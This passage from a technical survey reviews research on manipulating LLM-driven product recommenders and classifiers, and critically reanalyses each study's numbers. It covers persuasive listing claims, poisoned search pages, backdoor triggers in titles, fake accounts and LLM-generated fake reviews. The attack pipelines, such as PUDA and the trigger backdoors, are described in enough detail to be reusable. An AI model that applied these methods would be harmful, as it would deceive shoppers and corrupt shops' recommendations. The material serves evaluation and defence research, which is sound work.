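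The effect was weaker when the researchers repeated the test with real listings for laptops and dog toys from the 2023 Amazon data. With Claude 3.5, a popularity claim raised the recommendation rates of three laptops from 12% to 30%, 2% to 13%, and 12% to 32%, but did not change any laptop's position in the list. Real descriptions are longer, about 900 characters for the toys compared with 220 for the invented coffee machines, so one added claim is a smaller part of the text. Many also contain sales language already, which leaves less for an attacker to add.

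#### Real Amazon listings and one rewrite

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop with eight product categories and eight real Amazon listings in each. An assistant saw a screenshot of a results page and chose one product. After 200 trials, the researchers gave a second language model the page and every product's share of the purchases, and asked it to improve one product's description without inventing features. They then repeated the 200 trials with the products in the same positions.

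The chosen product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change wasn't statistically significant in 75% of the category-model pairs, and most of the average increase came from large gains in the other six pairs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, an iPhone cover gained 23.6 points and a toothpaste gained 9.0. If the 4.8-point average weights all eight categories equally, products in the other six categories gained an average of about one point.

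This attacker needed less access than TextFooler does but more than a copywriter has. It saw how often the assistant bought each competing product, whereas a real seller would know only its own sales. It made no queries after the rewrite, so the results are a reasonable estimate of what one informed attempt achieves.

#### Putting a price on a sentence

Recommendation rates can fail to distinguish weak claims from strong ones. When two products are otherwise identical, almost any difference can decide the choice, so both kinds of claim may win every time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) solved this by raising the price of the product with the added sentence until the model chose it only half the time. That increase is the sentence's price-equivalent.

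With GPT-4o, a claim of more than 10,000 customers was worth 12.9% of the price. For a garlic press at $20, the seller could charge about $2.58 more and still win half the choices. A neutral sentence about a printed serial number was also enough to win nearly every choice at equal prices, but its advantage disappeared at a 2% higher price. A tester who only counted choices would have called the two sentences equally persuasive. (When the rival product had a neutral sentence of similar length, the popularity claim was still worth 10.6%, so length explains little of it.)

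The results varied widely between models. A recommendation by experts was worth 19.8% with GPT-4o and 1.6% with Claude Sonnet. Claude Sonnet still responded to expert recommendations, choosing the recommended product more often at equal prices, but it abandoned that product as soon as the price rose. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing products with strong popularity claims at more than double the price. It also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the difference was 10%, so its results reflect its handling of prices more than persuasion.

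The relevance of a recommendation also mattered. With GPT-4o, a recommendation of a coffee machine by coffee experts had an effect of 21.6%, compared with 1.9% for a recommendation by audio experts. Buecheler and colleagues also found that the first of two products was chosen 56% of the time, so they placed each product first in half of the trials.

Across the three studies, claims of popularity are the seller's most reliable technique and claims of scarcity are the least reliable. Buecheler and colleagues found that a low-stock warning was worth at most 2% with any model that responded normally to the task, and Claude Sonnet chose the product with the warning only 19% of the time at equal prices. When Allouah and colleagues added a low-stock label to listings, the chance of a purchase fell or did not measurably change. Expert endorsements are less predictable. They strongly affected some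 models in the price test, and in the coffee-machine test they helped some models and hurt others.

#### Newer models and live products

Model updates can change these results. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the assistant's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top row. The price study is from October 2026, but its full set of sentences was run on GPT-4o, which is several generations old. The researchers also tested Jev, a 2026 model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text. With Jev, the strongest popularity claim was worth 15.4%, but the claim of 10,000 customers was worth only 2.0% and the expert endorsement 1.5%, so most of the effort of tuning a listing for GPT-4o would have been wasted.

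According to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), most of these tests also use requests written by the researchers and call the models through an API. A consumer product may add a system prompt, web search or shopping tool that changes which text reaches the model.

If a recommender uses web search, a seller can also try to influence it through pages outside the shop, where the shop's checks don't apply. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) replaced real brand names with invented ones in saved search results and asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for recommendations. With one altered page at the top of the results, the most vulnerable models recommended the invented brand in 27% of cases. With three altered pages, the rate ranged from 13.3% to 73.8% across the models.

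## Testing a recommender trained on poisoned titles, reviews and accounts

Training on poisoned titles, reviews and accounts changes the recommender itself. To measure that change, a tester trains one model on clean data and another on poisoned data, then compares their recommendation lists. Two training runs on the same clean data also give slightly different lists, so the tester should repeat the clean run a few times to measure this variation. A gain smaller than the variation is not evidence that the attack worked.

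### How poisoned data changes a model

Many recommenders learn by predicting a shopper's next purchase. Suppose 1,000 shoppers bought a certain chef's knife. The tenth most common next purchase is a sharpening steel, with 15 buyers, and nobody bought the garlic press. An attacker adds 20 fake accounts that buy the knife and then the press. A model that simply reproduced the frequencies would give the press this probability after the knife:

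$$p(\text{press}\mid\text{knife}) = \frac{n+m}{N+m} = \frac{0+20}{1000+20} \approx 2\%$$

Here $N$ is the number of genuine knife buyers, $n$ the number of them who bought the press next, and $m$ the number of fake accounts. The steel now has about 1.5%, so the press overtakes it and enters the top ten for people who have just bought the knife. In a shop with 100,000 knife buyers and 1,500 for the steel, the attacker would need more than 1,500 accounts. Fake accounts achieve most where genuine purchases are scarce, and they are scarce in most public datasets. (Real models also spread the effect, because training gives similar embeddings to products with similar buyers. Shoppers who bought a different knife may see the press too.)

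A backdoor trigger in a title works without linking a particular pair of products. In the attacker's training examples, the correct recommendation is always a product with the trigger. Because the trigger predicts the answer perfectly and the shopper's history hardly predicts it at all, the model learns to recommend any product with the trigger, even one that no fake account bought.

Some recommenders turn reviews into vectors for products and shoppers, so fake reviews can affect recommendations once the shop recomputes the vectors, even without retraining. Suppose one entry in the press's vector measures how much its reviews mention easy cleaning. If forty genuine reviews average 0.2 and ten bought ones average 0.9, the entry rises from 0.2 to 0.34, and the press becomes a better match for shoppers who write about cleaning. Retraining adds a second effect, because the fake five-star ratings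 train the model to predict that such shoppers like the press. A tester can separate the two effects by measuring the clean model's response to the new reviews before retraining it.

### PUDA: an attacker without the prompt or the model

The victim in PUDA is a LLaMA model with three billion parameters that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned to write out a shopper's next product.

The attacker starts by building a surrogate of the victim recommender. GPT-4o reads observed purchase histories and the purchase that followed each one, then generates instructions that might connect them. A program scores these instructions, combines and varies the best ones, and stops when the top score no longer rises. The attacker also trains a one-billion-parameter LLaMA on the victim's answers to slightly altered histories, querying the victim once for each. Then GPT-4o rewrites the target products' titles to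 imitate those of popular products and products the surrogate often recommends. Finally, a program creates fake accounts numbering 2% of the real users and gives each the average number of purchases.

The program scores an instruction by how well the surrogate, using it, predicts real shoppers' next purchases, so it finds an instruction that works well but may not resemble the shop's. The surrogate's lists did agree with the victim's more closely than those of surrogates built with two other prompt-search methods, and that agreement is what matters for the attack. But the surrogate and victim both come from the LLaMA family, which an outsider would have to guess. The attacker also sees a fifth of the real interactions. If this means a fifth of the shoppers, one altered copy of each history already takes about 8,000 queries.

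The rule for inventing purchases is odd because nothing in it favours the target products. Each fake account begins with a popular product. At every later step, the program considers the surrogate's suggestions, the most popular products and the targets, and adds whichever one keeps the text of the history closest to an average real history. A target therefore enters a fake history only when it happens to fit best. Anyone repeating the experiment should count how many fake accounts bought a target.

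#### How many shoppers saw the targets

Zhao and colleagues promoted five of the least popular products in the Beauty data. The hit ratio rose from 0.0105% to 0.0405% for top-10 lists, about 3.9 times the original, and from 0.0317% to 0.0927% for top-50 lists.

If the top-10 figures are shares of all 40,226 users, they amount to about 4 users before the attack and 16 after it. The attack used about 805 fake accounts with about 7,100 invented purchases in total, or 67 accounts for each additional user. However, Zhao and colleagues don't say how they combined the results for the five targets or how many users they tested. If the hit ratio is an average over the five products, the attack raised the total from about 21 list places to 81, or 13 fake accounts per added place. The test may also have been smaller, because most of the Beauty values are multiples of about 0.004%, which would be one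 hit in roughly 25,000 trials. In that case, each run found about three hits before the attack and ten after it. None of these readings gives a number much larger than a training run might produce by chance.

The catalogue has 54,542 products, so the average product appears in 0.018% of top-10 lists and 0.092% of top-50 lists. If the hit ratio is an average over the five targets, PUDA made these obscure products appear about twice as often as the average product in top-10 lists and almost exactly as often in top-50 lists. That would help a seller whose product few people see. If the hit ratio instead counts users who received any of the five, the targets still appeared less often than average products.

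The comparison attacks use the four search programs from the previous section to edit titles. Zhao and colleagues retrained the victim recommender on the edited titles, with and without randomly generated fake accounts. The table gives hit ratios on Beauty in percent.

| Titles | Top 10, titles only | Top 10, with fake accounts | Top 50, titles only | Top 50, with fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
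| Unchanged | 0.0105 | – | 0.0317 | – |
| TextFooler | 0.0079 | 0.0080 | 0.0159 | 0.0238 |
| BertAttack | 0.0119 | 0.0079 | 0.0199 | 0.0238 |
| PuncAttack | 0.0159 | 0.0159 | 0.0238 | 0.0318 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.0199 | 0.0318 | 0.0318 | 0.0450 |
| PUDA | – | 0.0405 | – | 0.0927 |

PUDA's lead over typing errors plus random accounts is 0.0087 percentage points in top-10 lists, or about two hits in 25,000, and is clearer in top-50 lists. On the Goodreads book data, inserting punctuation into titles, without any fake accounts, matched PUDA's top-50 hit ratio of 0.0657%, or about 4 of 6,031 users. On the Steam video game data, PUDA reached 0.1635% and the best rival 0.1470%, from a starting value of 0.0843%.

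The table has no row for fake accounts with unchanged titles, so it is unclear how much of PUDA's gain came from the new titles. The paper prints one rewritten Beauty title, for an eyebrow pencil, and it breaks the paper's own limit on changes. It keeps five of the original seven words and adds four, so its lexical similarity is 5/11, or 0.45, below the minimum of 0.7. The procedure allows this because it accepts the best title so far after a fixed number of attempts. The new title claims that the pencil lasts long and states its weight. As described, GPT-4o worked from titles alone, so it may have invented both details.

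#### Why title edits did so little here

In the 2024 experiments by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, TextFooler raised the top-50 exposure of Beauty products on a fine-tuned recommender from 0.432% to 1.886%. Here TextFooler halved the exposure, from 0.0317% to 0.0159%. The results don't conflict, because the two tests differ in many ways.

In the 2024 study, the attacker could query the victim model after every edit. Zhao and colleagues reused that study's code for these attacks but don't say which model guided the search. The 2024 victim had also finished training, so an edit that exploited a quirk in its weights kept working. Retraining produces new weights that may not have the quirk. The edited title also appears throughout training, so the model learns any misspelling as part of the product's normal name.

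The attacked recommenders also work differently. RecFormer, the recommender in the 2024 study, compares vectors, so a small shift in a product's vector can move it past many close rivals. The recommender that Zhao and colleagues attacked has to write out the product after seeing a handful of genuine purchases of it. Their targets were probably harder to promote too, because they chose only very unpopular products, while the 2024 study chose products at random.

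I suspect retraining and the choice of targets matter most, but nobody has changed one factor at a time. A tester could do so with little extra work by measuring the effect of the edited titles on a model already trained on clean data, then retraining the model on those titles and measuring again.

### A trigger in the title

An attacker who directly controls part of the training examples gets a much stronger result. In *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, Ning, Fan and Li (2025) attacked LLaRA, a recommender that picks one product from a list of candidates in its prompt. The prompt combines titles with vectors learned from purchase records. They added fake users until these made up 1% of the training examples. Each fake user had a history of random products or a copy of a real user's history, followed by a product with a trigger in its title. The trigger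 was a few characters, a word or a sentence.

After training, they added the trigger to one randomly chosen candidate in each test prompt. LLaRA recommended that candidate in 95.7% to 100% of cases, for every kind of trigger and on all three datasets. As a control, they tested a model trained on clean data. It chose the product with the trigger at most 7.4% of the time, so the high rates came from the poisoned training examples.

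The attack didn't damage ordinary recommendations, so a shop would find it hard to notice. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the poisoned model's first choice was right more often than the clean model's. On MovieLens, the rate of correct first choices rose from 41.1% to 47.4% with a word trigger. Poisoning is unlikely to improve a recommender, so these gains are probably training variation. The reported fractions fit test sets of 95 users for MovieLens and 122 for LastFM, a music dataset, so one user changes the rate by about a percentage point. Variation of this size can't explain the attack's near-total success on the triggered products.

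For TALLRec, the Yes-or-No recommender, the researchers poisoned one training example out of 16, or over 6% of the training set, so the attack's success there is less surprising.

The test places the triggered product among the candidates in every prompt, so a 99% success rate does not mean that 99% of shoppers would see the product recommended. In a large shop, an earlier retrieval step chooses the candidates. If that step selects the garlic press for 0.5% of shoppers, at most 0.5% will see it recommended, even if the trigger always works. A full test would include the retrieval step and measure what happens when several sellers use the same trigger and two of their products appear in one list.

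Ning and colleagues tested music, films and games, but no Amazon products. Amazon titles are full of model numbers and sizes, so a short string would look less strange in them than in a film title. It would also be more likely to occur in a rival's honest title, which would then profit from the same backdoor. The researchers imagine an employee who plants the trigger and sells it to merchants. That attacker has far more access than a seller. (Their paper also proposes a detector, P-Scanner, which belongs with the tests of defences.)

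### Reviews written by a language model

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, built fake accounts that post reviews as well as ratings. Their system, RAGAN, uses real shoppers' ratings as templates, preferring shoppers who bought products similar to the target. It adds a top rating for the target and has Gemini 1.5 Flash write a review for every product in the fake history. Gemini is given the product's picture and description, three genuine reviews of similar products as examples, and a style to imitate, such as that of a price-conscious shopper. A surrogate recommender and a detector, both of which use review text, then guide the choice of fake ratings.

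The Amazon datasets are small, with 1,429 users and 900 products in Musical Instruments and 2,928 users and 1,835 products in Automotive. The fake accounts equal 3% of the users. Against DeepCoNN, a neural network that reads reviews, the attack raised the target's hit ratio in top-10 lists from zero to 56.2% on Musical Instruments and 46.2% on Automotive. An earlier attack by the same group, which used reviews from the older model GPT-2, reached 39.9% and 27.6% respectively.

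Three percent of 1,429 users is 43 accounts, so the attacker gave the target 43 top ratings, nearly four times the roughly 11 reviews that an average product in this dataset has. The smallest attack, at 0.5% of users, added only seven reviews and still reached 33.2%. When a dataset is small, stating the attack size as a percentage of users makes it easy to miss how far the fake reviews of one product can outnumber the genuine ones.

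RAGAN also beat its rivals on three recommenders that use only ratings. On LightGCN, a graph-based model, it reached 25.7% on Musical Instruments, against 15.1% for the best attack without reviews. LightGCN doesn't read the fake reviews, so their text can have helped only indirectly, through the surrogate that reads it and guides the choice of ratings. When Yang and colleagues removed the example reviews from Gemini's prompt, LightGCN's figure fell to 19.7%, and DeepCoNN's fell from 56.2% to 40.6%. The drop for DeepCoNN is plausible evidence that better-written reviews make a stronger attack, but the drop for LightGCN suggests that something besides the wording changed between the runs, possibly just random variation in training.

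The experiments don't include a language-model recommender or compare the same accounts with and without their reviews. To measure what the text of fake reviews adds, a tester should keep every account, purchase and rating the same and delete only that text.

Attackers could also use language-model agents to generate entire fake user profiles, as in Agent4SR, which Zhao and colleagues mention. To compare such an attack with RAGAN, a tester would need to give both the same number of accounts and purchases.

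### Text and pictures together

Some recommenders use a product's picture as well as its text. Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *VENOMREC* that this protects such recommenders against attacks that change only the text, because the unchanged picture keeps the combined representation close to the original. Their attack therefore changes both. The attacker controls 0.1% of the users, who contribute reviews and images. The attacker averages the representations of popular products in the target's category, then alternately adjusts words and image features to move the target's representation towards that average.

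The main model attacked is VIP5, which feeds text and image vectors into a small language model. The test used Amazon's Clothing, Sports and Toys data, with one target product from the least popular fifth. On Clothing, where 0.1% of users is 39, the combined attack raised the target's exposure in top-20 lists from 0% to 71.7%, while the four text-only attacks reached between 1.1% and 5.7%. The combined attack reached 58.4% on Sports and 86.7% on Toys.

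At face value, 39 accounts put one obscure garment on the recommendation lists of about 28,000 of the 39,387 shoppers. Guan and colleagues don't state how many products the model ranks for each shopper, and the result is hard to interpret without that number. The clean model puts the shopper's real next purchase in its top 20 in 34% of cases, which is high for a ranking of all 23,033 Clothing products and looks more like a ranking of a short candidate list. If each candidate list held 100 products including the target, chance alone would give an exposure of 20%, and most of the rival attacks would have done worse than chance.

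The tests with a larger version of VIP5 add to this suspicion. On Toys, inserting the target at random places in 19 users' histories, without changing any text or images, gave an exposure of 95.4%, compared with 96.5% for the full attack. When nearly every attack succeeds, the test can't be used to distinguish good attacks from crude ones. The obvious fix would be to rank the whole catalogue.

Their breakdown of the attack on Clothing is more informative, because every row comes from the same setup.

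| What the attacker changes | Exposure, top 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Purchase histories only | 26.7% |
| Histories and image features | 41.7% |
| Histories, image features and text, each adjusted separately | 56.2% |
| All three, with text and image adjusted together | 71.7% |

On this dataset, changing the histories alone worked better than any rival attack, and adding text to the changed histories and image features gained about 14 more points. The table has no row for histories and text without image features, the combination that matters for a recommender that doesn't use images.

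The attack also weakened with more targets. Average exposure fell from 71.7% for one product to 29.0% for three and 13.0% for five. Guan and colleagues attribute this partly to dividing a fixed budget among more products, which promotes each one less, and partly to competition for places in the lists. The budget explanation fits better, because five products at 13.0% fill only about 0.65 of the 20 places on an average list.

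The attack, as described, adjusts the numerical features that the system computes from an image, but a reviewer uploads a photograph. A natural-looking photograph may not produce those features, so a test of a real attacker should start from the uploaded file.

### Recommenders that write product codes

Newer recommenders such as OneRec give each product a short code, a sequence of tokens computed from its features, and generate the code of the next product instead of its title. A seller's change to a title therefore has no effect until the shop recomputes the codes.

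In *AlignPoison* (October 2026), Zhang, Duan and colleagues tested such a recommender, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the codes. Titles, prompts and codes stayed fixed, and the attacker could only add invented purchase histories and look at recommendation lists. The trigger was a popular product instead of a string. Each fake history contained some other products, then the trigger, then the target.

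The researchers trained two models on data in which 1% of the histories were fake. The first model's fake histories were random and ended in the target product. The second model's were the same, but with the trigger product added just before the target. The researchers then tested both models on shoppers whose latest purchase was the trigger product.

| Dataset | Gain in top-10 hit rate, random histories | Gain with the trigger product |
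|---|---|---|
| Amazon Industrial and Scientific | 0.1 points | 43.3 points |
| Amazon Office Products | 0.0 points | 33.5 points |
| MicroLens (short videos) | 1.3 points | 9.8 points |

These gains apply only to shoppers who have just bought the trigger product. If a chef's knife is the latest purchase of 1% of shoppers, a gain of 43.3 points among them is only 0.43 points across all shoppers. That is still considerable for an unknown garlic press, and overall measures of quality would barely change.

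The full method chooses the products that come before the trigger. It queries the clean recommender and keeps the histories after which it already tends to recommend the trigger product, giving a higher score $U(Q)$ to a history $Q$ made of products that appear often in its lists. The fake histories are then divided in these proportions:

$$\pi(Q) = \frac{e^{U(Q)/\alpha}}{\sum_{Q'} e^{U(Q')/\alpha}}$$

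The setting $\alpha$ controls how strongly the attacker concentrates the fakes on the best histories. With scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the better history gets 88% of the fakes when $\alpha = 0.1$ and 55% when $\alpha = 1$. Zhang and colleagues report that this method improved the gain by up to 16.3 points over competing ways of choosing histories. Finding the histories takes at least one query for each starting product in the catalogue.

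### The same idea without any text

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on recommenders that read no text. The attacker trains a substitute model on part of the data and looks for a product that is easier to promote than the target. The fake accounts then buy both, so that the target benefits from the other product's success. On Amazon Books, the attack was tested against WRMF, a classic model that uses only purchase records. The target reached a top-20 hit ratio of 1.1429% when fake accounts equalled 0.1% of users, and 0.3810% when they equalled 0.05%. The closest rival attack scored zero in both cases.

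Mao and colleagues point out that on a platform with a million users, 0.05% is 500 accounts, while the 1% that earlier attacks needed is 10,000. But the two hit ratios may rest on little evidence. They equal 6/525 and 2/525 exactly, so they could come from six hits and two hits, or from some multiple of these.

IndirectAD gained over a percentage point with a twentieth of PUDA's share of fake accounts. The victims, target products and data all differ, so this doesn't prove that text is useless to an attacker, but it does mean that a study of poisoned text should also run its attack with the text unchanged. The tester can train four models, one on clean data, one with only the titles or reviews changed, one with only the fake accounts added, and one with both. If the accounts alone give the press 1.0% exposure and both together give it 1.1%, a filter for suspicious text would reduce that exposure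 by at most 0.1 percentage points. Each of the four models needs several training runs, all with the same targets.

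## Testing product classification when a product's text is changed after training

Suppose a shop's classifier has put a garlic press in Kitchen, and the seller then edits the description. The shop runs the same classifier on the new text, which may move the press to another category. A tester repeats this with several hundred products and counts how many change category.

The tester first runs the classifier on every test product with its original text, and often keeps only the products the classifier labels correctly. The tester then alters a product's text, recomputes everything the system derives from it, such as an embedding or a prompt, and runs the classifier again. The tester can alter one product at a time, which leaves its neighbours' text intact, or thousands at once, which changes the text of many neighbours too.

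### Swapping words until the label changes

*TrustGLM* tested three graph language models, all built on open language models from 2023. GraphPrompter gives the language model a product's text and a vector from a GNN. LLaGA gives the model vectors for the product and its surroundings in the graph. GraphTranslator first passes the text vectors through GraphSAGE, the GNN that keeps a node's own text separate from its neighbours' average.

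The two attack programs, HLBB and TextHoaxer, replace words and get only the model's output category as feedback. A seller could get the same feedback, because shops show a product's category on its page, but each attempt would require editing the listing and waiting for the shop to reclassify it.

An attacker who sees only the predicted category can't tell whether replacing a word has brought the classifier closer to moving the press out of Kitchen. The programs therefore start by replacing enough words that the classifier gets the product wrong, then search for versions closer in meaning to the original that it still gets wrong. HLBB keeps a population of such versions, which it mutates and combines. TextHoaxer keeps a single version and tries to make its word changes as few and as small as possible.

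The table gives the results on the ogbn-products sample.

| Model | Accuracy before | After HLBB | HLBB success rate | After TextHoaxer | TextHoaxer success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphPrompter | 79.98% | 56.18% | 29.75% | 59.59% | 25.49% |
| LLaGA | 73.08% | 52.01% | 28.83% | 45.71% | 37.44% |
| GraphTranslator | 24.56% | 22.16% | 9.76% | 20.82% | 15.21% |

The researchers extrapolated the "after" columns from three rounds of attacks on a 10% sample of the correctly classified products, so LLaGA's figure after TextHoaxer is 73.08% × (1 − 0.3744), apart from rounding. LLaGA's accuracy would fall to 45.71% only if someone attacked every product that it labels correctly, one at a time, with the neighbours' texts unchanged. If attackers targeted 1% of those products, accuracy would fall to about 72.8%. The success rate is the better summary for a shop, since an attacker with this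 much access could change the predicted category of more than a third of the listings they tried.

The samples were fairly small. Every accuracy that *TrustGLM* measured directly on this graph is a multiple of 0.02%, which is consistent with a test set of 5,000 products. If so, each round attacked about 400 products for GraphPrompter, 365 for LLaGA and 123 for GraphTranslator. HLBB's 9.76% success rate against GraphTranslator would then mean about 12 successful attacks per round.

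GraphTranslator looks the most robust, but it labelled only a quarter of the products correctly before the attack. Each model was attacked only on products it had labelled correctly, so the three success rates cover different sets of products. If GraphTranslator recognises only the most obvious products, such as a cookbook with "cookbook" in its title, replacing a few words is unlikely to change its labels. A fairer comparison would use only the products that all three models label correctly before the attack.

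The paper contradicts itself about LLaGA. Its comparison of attack types describes LLaGA as more resilient to text attacks because it relies more on the graph. But in the paper's results, attacks succeed most often against LLaGA, out of the three models, in six of eight comparisons across four graphs, as an earlier passage notes. These results are more reliable than the later description.

They also show that a model which receives only vectors, as LLaGA does, is not safe from edited words.

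LLaGA depends heavily on a product's neighbours too. *TrustGLM* also tested changing links without changing the texts, using a GCN as the surrogate model. Nettack, which alters the graph separately for each target product, cut LLaGA's accuracy on ogbn-products from 73.08% to 30.16%, but GraphPrompter's only from 79.98% to 77.78%. Products in this sample have fewer than three neighbours on average, so changing a few links can replace most of the neighbour information LLaGA receives.

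### Changing the list of categories

A graph language model usually chooses from a list of categories in its prompt. *TrustGLM* changed that list but left the products and links as they were. It either shuffled the categories or added an equal number of wrong ones, taken from other Amazon graphs or from graphs of academic papers.

| List of categories (ogbn-products) | GraphPrompter | LLaGA |
|---|---|---|
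| Original | 79.98% | 73.08% |
| Shuffled | 63.66% | 73.42% |
| Other Amazon categories placed first | 45.92% | 70.28% |
| Other Amazon categories placed last | 77.92% | 72.82% |
| Academic categories placed first | 34.20% | 67.30% |
| Academic categories placed last | 73.74% | 73.06% |

GraphPrompter had presumably learned each category's position in the list. Placing the academic categories first lowered its accuracy by 46 percentage points, while placing them last lowered it by 6. On the Amazon Computers graph, placing them first cut GraphPrompter's accuracy from 78.31% to 20.89% and LLaGA's from 87.41% to 77.70%.

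A seller can't edit this list, so these results are little evidence about manipulation by sellers. A shop could do the same damage by accident, for example by adding a department at the top of the list. The results also matter to anyone running a text attack, because if a test changes both the listing and the category order, the tester could attribute errors caused by the order to the listing. The shuffled figures come from one fixed random order, so a tester should try several.

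The loss from the other Amazon categories may be slightly overstated, because some of them could describe a product as well as its official category does, and the test counts such an answer as wrong. The academic categories don't have this problem because they don't describe products.

### How much the neighbours protect a listing

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning on Graphs with Large Language Models (LLMs)* that language models resist text attacks better than what they call shallow models, which work from features such as word counts. They used SemAttack, which replaces words with others of similar meaning, on 200 random nodes in each of six graphs, including Amazon's History graph.

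They fed each kind of text feature into two classifiers: a GCN, which combines a product's features with those of its neighbours, and a plain neural network, which ignores links. The table gives the attack success rates on History.

| Text features | Plain network, no links | GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 74.5% | 18.4% |
| Sentence-BERT | 76.7% | 13.4% |
| E5 | 61.5% | 6.5% |
| LLaMA | 65.1% | 15.9% |
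| LLaMA, fine-tuned | 57.0% | 6.9% |

The choice of classifier mattered far more than the choice of text features. With any of the features, the attack changed more than half of the labels when the classifier ignored links and fewer than a fifth when it used them.

Language models helped less consistently. Under a GCN, the attack's success rate was 18.4% with word counts and 15.9% with the general LLaMA model, a small difference given the LLaMA result's standard deviation of 8.5 points. On Cora, a graph of academic papers, word counts under a GCN resisted the attack better than Sentence-BERT, E5 and the general LLaMA did. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because word-count features cover a limited vocabulary and the substitutes are often rare words outside it, which are lost when the text is converted to numbers. Only the fine-tuned LLaMA performed well on all six graphs under a GCN, with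 an attack success rate that was either the lowest or within half a point of the lowest.

The successful attacks on History were mostly on short descriptions. With the fine-tuned LLaMA and a GCN, descriptions that lost their correct label averaged 73 words, compared with 140 for those that kept it. Only 6.9% of attacks succeeded, so the 73-word average is based on about nine to fourteen books per run, but the pattern makes sense because each replaced word is a larger part of a short text. On WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, the attack also worked more often on nodes with few links. A new listing with a short description and no sales history has both weaknesses.

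Guo and colleagues also tested language models that write out the category, but only on academic graphs. On Cora, the attack succeeded on 1.2% of the papers against the fine-tuned InstructGLM and 10.2% against a GCN. GPT-3.5 did worse than a GCN on every graph. On the arXiv graph, the attack's success rate against GPT-3.5 was 13% to 21%, depending on the number of worked examples in the prompt, compared with 5% against the GCN. In all these tests, the attacker chose the words by trying them on a GCN with Sentence-BERT features, so the text used against InstructGLM and GPT-3.5 was designed to fool a different model. The programs in *TrustGLM* instead queried the model under attack.

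### Replacing the whole text

In *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) criticized earlier tests for two reasons. First, the tests used word-replacement attacks, which transfer badly from one model to another, and when an attack barely works, the most accurate model on clean data also looks the most robust. Second, the tests included models far less accurate than an ordinary trained GNN, such as InstructGLM and GPT used without training examples. Lei and colleagues argued that comparing the robustness of such weak models is invalid.

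They therefore used only models with competitive accuracy and replaced the entire texts of 40% of the test nodes. They also kept the test nodes out of training, because a model that had seen a product's original text might answer from memory when given the altered version. Their published code lists GPT-4o-mini as the model used for the language-model attacks.

Simple GNNs, such as a GCN, did best in this test. A Mistral model fine-tuned on the texts of products and their neighbours lost much of its accuracy, and so did GraphGPT, another graph language model. Some GNNs designed to resist false links also did badly, including GNNGuard, which ignores links between nodes with dissimilar features. If the seller changes the press's text to describe a tent, its features no longer resemble those of the cutting board and the chopping bowl. GNNGuard then ignores the links to them, which would have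 kept the press classified as Kitchen.

Lei and colleagues call this a trade-off between text and structure. Classifiers that depend on the product's own text withstand false links but fail when the text is false, and classifiers that depend on neighbours do the opposite. LLaGA belonged to the group that depends on neighbours and stayed comparatively stable under their text attack, although it was often the most affected model in *TrustGLM*. Their main results are average ranks across graphs, including Amazon's History and Photo, so they show the order of the models more clearly than the size of the losses. (The same researchers also altered training texts, and Ma and colleagues found that such poisoning did little harm to LLM-enhanced GNNs, as the next section explains.)

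### Thirteen models without training on the graph

*ZeroGAR* (September 2026) used this attack on a different kind of classifier. Its 13 models are zero-shot, meaning they learned from other graphs and had no labelled examples from the graph they were tested on. They trained on ogbn-products before classifying the books in History and Children. A shop might use such a model for a new department with no labelled products.

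The researchers gave the language model Qwen3.6-27B each selected text, its category and its neighbours' categories, and asked it to write a text of similar length that was as different as possible from the original and did not belong to the original category. They did this for 10%, 20% or 40% of the test nodes. In History, 40% is about 3,300 books, so the attacker resembles a dataset supplier more than a seller.

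The models fall into three groups. Four are GNN-based and compare a node's vector with the vectors of category descriptions. Four are language models that receive the product and its neighbours as plain text. Five receive the graph as vectors called graph tokens, usually along with the product's text. Averaged over six graphs and the three attack sizes, relative accuracy fell by 8.28% for the GNN-based models, 21.19% for the plain-text models and 20.27% for the graph-token models.

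When targets are chosen at random, a classifier that ignores neighbours can lose at most about 23.3% on average over these three attack sizes. The language-model groups lost almost that much, so the rewriting nearly always worked on them. The GNN-based models lost about a third as much.

The averages also don't show how badly many of these models classify Amazon books before any attack. The table shows accuracy on the two Amazon graphs, before the attack and with 40% of test texts rewritten.

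| Model | How it receives the graph | History, before | History, after | Children, before | Children, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCLIP | GNN-based | 56.85% | 50.86% | 21.11% | 14.30% |
| OFA | GNN-based | 5.99% | 5.85% | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Words | 39.84% | 26.81% | 31.25% | 17.10% |
| Qwen3 8B | Words | 24.70% | 17.01% | 30.45% | 16.87% |
| TEA-GLM | Graph tokens | 29.05% | 19.06% | 19.51% | 13.50% |
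| LLaGA | Graph tokens | 23.10% | 15.35% | 15.71% | 10.82% |

Random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time on History, which has 12 categories, and 4.2% on Children, which has 24. OFA did worse than that on both graphs before any text was changed, yet its small losses under attack help make the GNN-based group look robust. Without an attack, only three of the 13 models exceeded 30% accuracy on History, and only two did on Children. The GCNs that Guo and colleagues trained on a small number of labelled History books reached between 51% and 67%. Lei and colleagues' objection to weak models therefore applies to most of *ZeroGAR*'s Amazon results, even though the attack itself came from their work.

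GraphCLIP is the most useful comparison on History because it was the most accurate model both before and after the attack. Its relative drop at the largest attack size was 10.5%, compared with 32.7% for Llama. On Children, the relative drops were 32.3% for GraphCLIP and 45.3% for Llama, but Llama was still more accurate after the attack.

#### Labels that change without an edit

The accuracy figures in *ZeroGAR* understate the effect of rewriting product texts. When 10% of the History test texts were rewritten, Llama's accuracy fell only from 39.84% to 36.83%, but the attack's success rate was 40.95%, meaning that about four in ten of the books it had labelled correctly now had wrong labels.

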